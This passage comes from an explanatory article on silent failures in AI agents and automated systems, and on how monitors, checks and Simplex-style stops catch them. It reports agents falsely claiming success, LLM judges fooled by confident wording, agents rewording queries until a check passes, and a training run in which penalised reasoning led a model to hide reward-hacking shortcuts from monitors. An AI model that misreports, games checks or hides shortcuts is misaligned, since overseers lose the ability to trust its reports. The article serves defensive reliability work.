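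The telecom result is the most striking. In that setting, the simulated customer can check independently whether the agent's action worked, which may make a false claim of success hard to sustain. Advani doesn't claim that this caused the difference. Telecom was the only setting where a second party could check, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

Among the customer-service agents, false success made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning, which seemed to protect agents against silent ingestion in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. But its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

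### Automatic judges

Companies often monitor agents with another language model, called a judge, which reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored such judges by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each judge gives every run a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

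On the customer-service runs, Advani tried five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65. Giving them the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen, did not help. The judges tended to rate a run as complete if the agent's language was confident, whatever the outcome. Newer models may well do better.

A much simpler program reached 0.83. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. If staff review the 10 percent of runs that the program ranks as most suspicious, they will find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. The judge was tested on a set in which nearly half the runs were false successes, so any 10 percent of the runs could have contained only about a fifth of the false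 successes. But the judge's published error rates imply that staff would find only about 16 percent in the natural mix of runs, so the program would still find far more.

Out of 1,000 runs in that mix, about 70 would be false successes. The program would flag 100 runs, of which 50 would be false successes and 50 false alarms, and it would miss the other 20 false successes. The program also depends on the vocabulary of the subject it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69.

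On the personal apps, Advani reports 0.95 for the simple program and at most 0.54 for the judges. This comparison is weak evidence about monitoring, because all the runs had failed. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would score 0.5. The program was separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, a difference an operator can see by reading the agent's report.

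Conventional tests can also miss a subtle failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired security-sensitive code, and confirmed 170 cases in which the new code passed its tests but was insecure. In one, the agent was supposed to stop outsiders from slipping commands into a program. It limited the length of the input but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

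Some of these systems had a second agent review the code, but in the 170 cases the review didn't stop the insecure version. Problems that reviewers fixed would not be among the 170, so the study doesn't show how many they catch. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

### People as monitors

A person who reads the output can notice faults that no one has written a check for, but may take a long time to find them. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent compares ten random records a day with their invoices. If 5 percent of the records are wrong, the operator has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one wrong record on a given day, and will find the fault after about two and a half days on average. If 0.5 percent are wrong, the chance is 5 percent a day and the average is about 20 days. These figures hold only if the operator recognises every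 error. Comparing an amount with an invoice is easy, but participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers from language models.

Automation may also make people worse at noticing and handling its failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation improves results when it works and makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther. The evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which largely the same team combined 18 experiments. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

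For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse performance, and 0 if there was no relation. It averaged +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down.

The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The figure for breakdowns in that case was −0.90, but it appears from the table of individual results to come from only two experiments.

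These breakdowns are hard failures because the automation stopped completely and the person had to take over. The evidence on subtle failures is less direct. It comes from 11 experiments on situation awareness, or how well people understood what was going on. In some, researchers counted how often people followed the machine's wrong advice without noticing. Across all 11 experiments, the average was −0.29, but only five showed a loss of awareness with more automation, while four showed no effect and two showed a gain.

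Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions on expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the scenario, measures and results were not a proper test of it. The effect is therefore fairly well supported for novices doing laboratory tasks and disputed for experienced operators. All of the experiments predate today's language-model agents. These agents choose and carry out actions, so if the result extends to them, their operators would be among the most affected.

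### When training hides the signs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or program that reads it may catch a fault that the answer doesn't show. During training, for instance, a model may find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The shortcut often appears in the model's written reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of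 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

An operator who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. But if the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The drifted thermostat's display was misleading in a similar way.

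This was a small run that was not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite this case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even after the accidental penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading the reasoning could have found most of them.

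## Designs that make a capable system stop

A monitor that finds a shortcut in a model's written reasoning only produces a warning, and the model carries on unless something stops it. Engineers who want a capable system to fail hard have to build in a way to stop it. This is worth doing wherever the system has a safe state. If it has none, they can still limit the damage from a wrong action.

A working stop has three parts, which designs often confuse:

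- Evidence is a result that shows something is wrong.
- Permission means that the system may stop, and that stopping counts as an acceptable outcome.
- Enforcement means that something other than the faulty part carries out the stop.

The Viessmann boiler control tests the sensor, which can give it a reason to stop. Its listed responses include a lockout, so it has permission to stop, and it enforces the stop by shutting off the burner itself. When Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, it had a reason and permission to do so, but nothing enforced the order until she killed its processes.

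### Silent faults in public services

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested how much each part matters when agents fetch data from web services that ignore part of a request. For example, an agent might ask a catalogue how many of its samples are human but get the filter's name slightly wrong. A strict service would return an error, but a lenient one would ignore the unknown filter, count every sample and return that number with the status code for success.

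The researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. GitHub's search returned 55,661 instead of 17,225, an error that a user would be less likely to notice. Three services ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Of the 14 services that could be tested for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 services failed silently on at least one of these mistakes.

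The mistake was in the request each time, so the service's designers may not consider this their fault, but the user still gets a wrong number.

### A check that does not need the right answer

A bare count in the right format contains no sign of the fault, so the harness has to get its evidence elsewhere. Dip and colleagues have it send the same service two more queries. For a request with conditions A and B, the three counts should satisfy

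N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

because every record that meets A either meets B or does not. Suppose 120 records meet A, and 45 of those also meet B. A correct service returns 45 and 75, which add up to 120. A service that ignores B returns 120 for "A and B" and 120 for "A and not B", and 240 does not equal 120. The harness can detect the fault without knowing that the right answer is 45.

It repeats the test for each condition, so a request with three conditions takes six extra queries.

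The check misses some faults because the equation still holds. A service might match only the beginning of a word, so that a search for "tumor" also finds "tumor-adjacent". If this raises the count for "A and B" from 45 to 50, it also lowers the count for "A and not B" from 75 to 70, and the sum is still 120. The check also can't detect that the agent forgot to send a condition.

The check can also fail when the count is right. If the service handles "and" correctly but ignores "not", the 45 is correct and only the harness's query returns a wrong result. Records with no value for B can make the check fail too, since they may meet neither condition.

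### Evidence, permission and enforcement

In the main experiment, agents had to say how many of 400 invented catalogue records met two or three conditions. Seven open models each did 36 such tasks twice under each of six faults, and twice with no fault. One fault made the service drop the last condition, and another made it treat "and" as "or". Each fault lasted for the whole run, so asking again gave the same wrong number.

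| What the harness did | Wrong answers under faults | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

To separate evidence from enforcement, the researchers also had another language model judge each result. They varied whether the judge saw the extra counts and whether its verdict was binding:

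| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when the judge advised the agent | Wrong answers when the harness blocked flagged results |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The extra counts as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking without evidence and giving evidence only as advice both achieved almost nothing. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor was weak on partial data because it also lacked evidence.

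The agents' stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. These failures were not entirely subtle, because a careful reader of those answers could have noticed a sign of trouble. But when the judge had seen the extra counts and flagged a result, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of runs. By the abstention threshold, a confidence of 0.43 justifies an answer only if the penalty for a wrong one is less than about three quarters of the reward for a right one.

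Permission to abstain made a large but uneven difference. With a warning and permission, one model gave no wrong answers, while 59 percent of another's answers were wrong. When agents had permission but no evidence to make them doubt a count, 73.3 percent of answers were wrong because the agents had no reason to decline.

The enforced version, which Dip and colleagues call SilentGuard, depends much less on the model. When a count fails the check, the harness repeats the request once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes the number before the agent sees the response. It then accepts a final answer only if the number came from a query that passed. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. With SilentGuard, the highest rate of wrong answers among the seven models was 3.7 percent.

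Removing the failed count is important. In a variant that accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed one visible, some agents kept changing the query until its count passed, then reported that count as the answer to the original question. This left 8.8 percent of answers wrong on average, and 24.8 percent for one model.

Stronger models had the same problem. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59 to 89.4 percent of unguarded runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, though it was the most accurate of the three when nothing was faulty. With a warning, Sol's rate fell to 11.3 percent, but the other two were still wrong more than half the time. Withholding the count reduced wrong answers to 1.4 percent or less for all three.

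When these three models were told to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent, but correct answers on tasks with no fault also fell, from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. Ordinary code in the harness ran the same check without that loss.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by not answering. Under faults, 95.8 percent of its runs ended without a count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent.

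The overall tradeoff depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, Dip and colleagues calculate that SilentGuard answers 67 percent of tasks, with 3.3 percent of its answers wrong. An unguarded agent answers 90 percent, with 24.6 percent wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 200 fewer wrong answers and about 30 fewer correct ones.

The trade-off is worse with unfamiliar faults. After freezing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, but correct ones also fell, from 38.9 to 19 percent. The check missed two of the six kinds completely. With another kind, the service's count was right in 27 of 36 tasks, but the harness withheld the answer in all 36.

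The harness could instead try to repair a bad count by computing it another way. On the faults it was designed for, this repair gave 57.3 percent correct answers and 3 percent wrong ones. On the six new kinds of fault, it produced 49 wrong counts and marked them as verified. A user would trust those more than an ordinary answer, so the repair made the failures subtler.

A much simpler check worked well on live services. Agents received instructions for nine public services with one filter name slightly wrong. Without SilentGuard, open models answered 89.8 percent of questions wrongly and 3.5 percent correctly. With it, they answered 21.3 percent wrongly and 69.5 percent correctly. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing each filter name with the service's published list and rejecting any name not on it. This caused a hard failure at one step, with an error message before the request ran.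 The agent could then often find the right name and try again, which prevented a subtle failure of the whole task.

Not every check is reliable enough to justify withholding. Some services do not allow an exact test like the count equation, so the harness has to learn from past responses what a normal one looks like. For a rule that has held in *n* fault-free examples, it estimates the chance of a false alarm as

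1 / (n + 2)

and withholds the result only if this is 1 percent or less, which takes at least 98 examples. With fewer examples, it shows the result with a warning.

### The Simplex architecture

Unlike a web service, a moving machine cannot wait while a harness sends more queries, because it needs its next command within milliseconds. The Simplex architecture provides a stop for such machines. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

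Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the items. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

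Checking a sorted list is easy, but nobody can quickly check whether a steering command is the best one. Simplex asks an easier question, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could bring the machine back to safety from that state.
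4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over before the machine reaches that state.
5. Once the machine is well inside the safe region, the complex controller gets control back.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to be a sufficiently simple and verified way to keep or restore safety, so it doesn't need to do the complex controller's job. Unlike a comparison between two copies of a program, a Simplex monitor can catch an error that the complex controller makes every time, if the error would take the machine out of the recoverable region.

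Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex. A second controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older rules can handle.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks. In one test, a network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The monitor computed an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The simple controller took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. Without that gap, control could switch between the two many times a second when the pole was near the edge.

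Their other machine was a small rover driving down a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The monitor ran in a separate part of the computer and read distances directly from a laser sensor, so a fault in the network could not disable it.

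### A learned controller on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that could deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its complex controller was a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. Two simple path-following controllers served as backups. One could recover from a wider range of positions and the other drove faster, so the system could start a recovery with the first and finish it with the second.

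The researchers computed in advance the positions and headings from which each backup could recover. While the robot drove, the monitor compared its predictions with these results 20 times a second. Each comparison took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available.

The network drove three runs on an outdoor track and needed three takeovers, the longest lasting about a second. This count excludes takeovers at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to discontinuities there. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path.

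Earlier tests show how much the design depends on the monitor's prediction. The researchers deliberately made the complex controller steer the wrong way. In a simulation that matched their equations exactly, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by 5 to 11 metres because the equations left out effects such as slipping wheels. Looking 10 steps ahead still allowed three violations when both backups were in use, while looking 15 steps ahead prevented them all. The mathematical guarantee covered only the equations, so the researchers had to find the margin for the real robot by experiment.

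Simplex protects a boundary but does not check the goal. If someone gave the robot the path to the wrong house, it would stay within 1 metre of that path and the monitor would not intervene. A Simplex monitor would not have helped the CoinRun network find the coin either. Simplex also needs a boundary that the monitor can measure. Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but a monitor that relied on a driverless car's perception software would miss the same closed lane as the car.

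### Testing by fault injection

Fault injection can measure the coverage of a single check, and it can also show how a whole system fails, which tests without faults reveal little about. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one form of the practice, chaos engineering, to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its live systems to find weaknesses.

To test an agent, researchers usually alter a tool's response, choosing the kind of fault, the step where it occurs and how long it lasts. Iannillo and colleagues inject permanent, transient and intermittent faults in proportions that match the failures reported in real projects. Duration matters because a retry may clear a short fault but not a permanent one. In one test by Dip and colleagues, where faults hit only the first call, sending every request twice completed 60.4 percent of tasks, compared with 47.6 percent for SilentGuard. However,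 sending every request twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run.

Testers can also damage the model itself. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 6,814 runs, some of them fault-free. In the others, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (a number inside the model) and left it corrupted for the whole run, while the tools worked normally.

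A useful record says whether the system stopped, whether it said so and how long that took. For the agent that runs a building's heating, an invented test log might look like this:

| Injected fault | Did heating stop? | Did the agent report a problem? | Time until the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | n/a |
| Sensor disconnected | Yes | Yes | 1 minute |
| Sensor stuck at 60 °C | No | Yes | 6 hours |
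| Sensor reads 10 °C too high | No | No | None in a 7-day test |

The disconnected sensor causes a hard failure. The stuck sensor causes a subtle failure with a silent period of six hours, and the biased one causes a subtle failure that outlasts the test. In a log that recorded only whether the heating kept running, the biased sensor would appear to work perfectly.

A test of whether agents notice faults needs a fault-free condition, because agents also report problems that do not exist. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials with four kinds of fault and a fault-free condition. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an error, 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8 percent when there was no fault. The 58.8 percent figure therefore overstates how well they detected wrong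 values.

Establishing whether a fault changed the outcome also requires repeated fault-free runs. In the same study, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. After a timeout, 59.6 percent of runs matched a fault-free run. Most of the mismatch after timeouts was therefore ordinary variation, which a comparison against perfect agreement would have attributed to the timeouts. Only removing a tool altogether clearly did harm, lowering the match rate to 39.9 percent.

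A single pass rate can hide the difference between hard and subtle failures. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault. On average, they passed about 9 out of 10 trials when a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than 5 out of 10 when it returned bad data. A test suite made up mostly of tools failing to run would make the same agents look much safer than one made up mostly of tools returning bad data.

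The number of steps also affects the results. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the chance of a fault per step, not per task. At 10 percent per step, a two-step task has a 19 percent chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 65 percent chance, so comparing their failure rates directly would be misleading.

Engineers can make the test fairer by holding back some faults until they have finished the design. Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults after SilentGuard was finished, so nobody could have tuned it to pass them. Its much weaker result on those six is probably a better guide to how it would handle the next unfamiliar fault.

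### Needless stops and missed faults

One objection to all these designs is that a system provides less service when it stops more often. People who see many false alarms may also learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones.

The arithmetic supports this worry when faults are rare. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, the judge that saw the extra counts flagged 82.4 percent of runs with a fault and 13.9 percent of runs without one. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 runs have a fault:

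| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 100 | 82 |
| Without a fault | 9,900 | 1,376 |

The judge catches most faults, but only about one in 18 of its alarms is real, so an operator could understandably stop reading them.

Whether to stop on such an alarm depends on the costs. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is real, *S* the cost of a stop and *M* the cost of missing a fault. If a stop costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents the damage when it is, stopping is cheaper when

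q × M > S

With *q* at 1 in 18, stopping is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs at least 18 times as much as a stop. Suppose a stop in the invoice agent costs €5 of a clerk's time. If a wrong record costs €200 to correct later, continuing after an alarm costs about €11 on average, so the agent should stop. If the correction costs only €50, continuing costs less than €3 on average, so the agent should continue and mark the record for a later check.

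Dip and colleagues use their results to make a similar comparison between the harm from a wrong answer and the value of a correct one. For the faults they designed the check to catch, SilentGuard beats an unguarded agent if the harm is more than 0.2 times the value. That threshold rises to 0.5 for new faults, and to 1.9 for new faults when the answer is a list of records. Withholding an answer is therefore easier to justify for a count that goes into a medical study than for a list that someone only wants to browse.

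A stop can do more harm when many systems stop at once. During the San Francisco blackout, the harm from a stop rose as more Waymo cars joined the queue for confirmation. An estimate of *S* should cover such cases.

Better evidence can reduce both needless stops and missed faults, whereas making a check less sensitive reduces needless stops but misses more faults. The count equation raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from live services. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent, which is still less than half the judge's rate. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, using both backup controllers let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before a takeover, without ever reaching the 1-metre limit. With only one controller, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, depending on which was used. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safe controller that passes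 some information to the complex one so that the complex one causes fewer takeovers.

Enforcement also makes the design depend less on operators' attention. If an operator ignores a warning, the wrong value still goes into the accounts unless the harness has withheld it. People can still switch off a check that stops them too often, so false alarms remain a problem.

### When a reduced mode is better

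Some systems cannot safely stop completely. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that if both engines of a 787 fail, the autopilot stays engaged during attempts to relight them. A small turbine driven by the passing air supplies its power. If the autopilot shut down then, the crew would have one more task when they were busiest.

Continuing in a reduced mode is better than stopping when a stop would do serious harm and the system can still do something useful without the failed part. The rover's speed limits, for example, keep it moving near an obstacle, but slowly enough to stop in time.

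The reduced mode must not depend on the suspect information. A heating agent that has lost its water temperature reading could run the burner at a fixed low setting, with an independent cut-out against overheating. If it instead heated the water according to its own estimate of 60 °C, it would depend on a number that may be wrong. Dip and colleagues' harness can similarly withhold one value and name another tool that could supply it, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

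People can miss a reduced mode even when the system signals it. If a heating system is missing a sensor and runs at a fixed setting, the house may be comfortable enough in mild weather that nobody looks at the display. The sensor then goes unrepaired until the first hard frost, when the fixed setting is too low. A reminder that repeats until someone acknowledges it would prevent this, and so would a time limit after which the system stops, provided it has a safe state by then.
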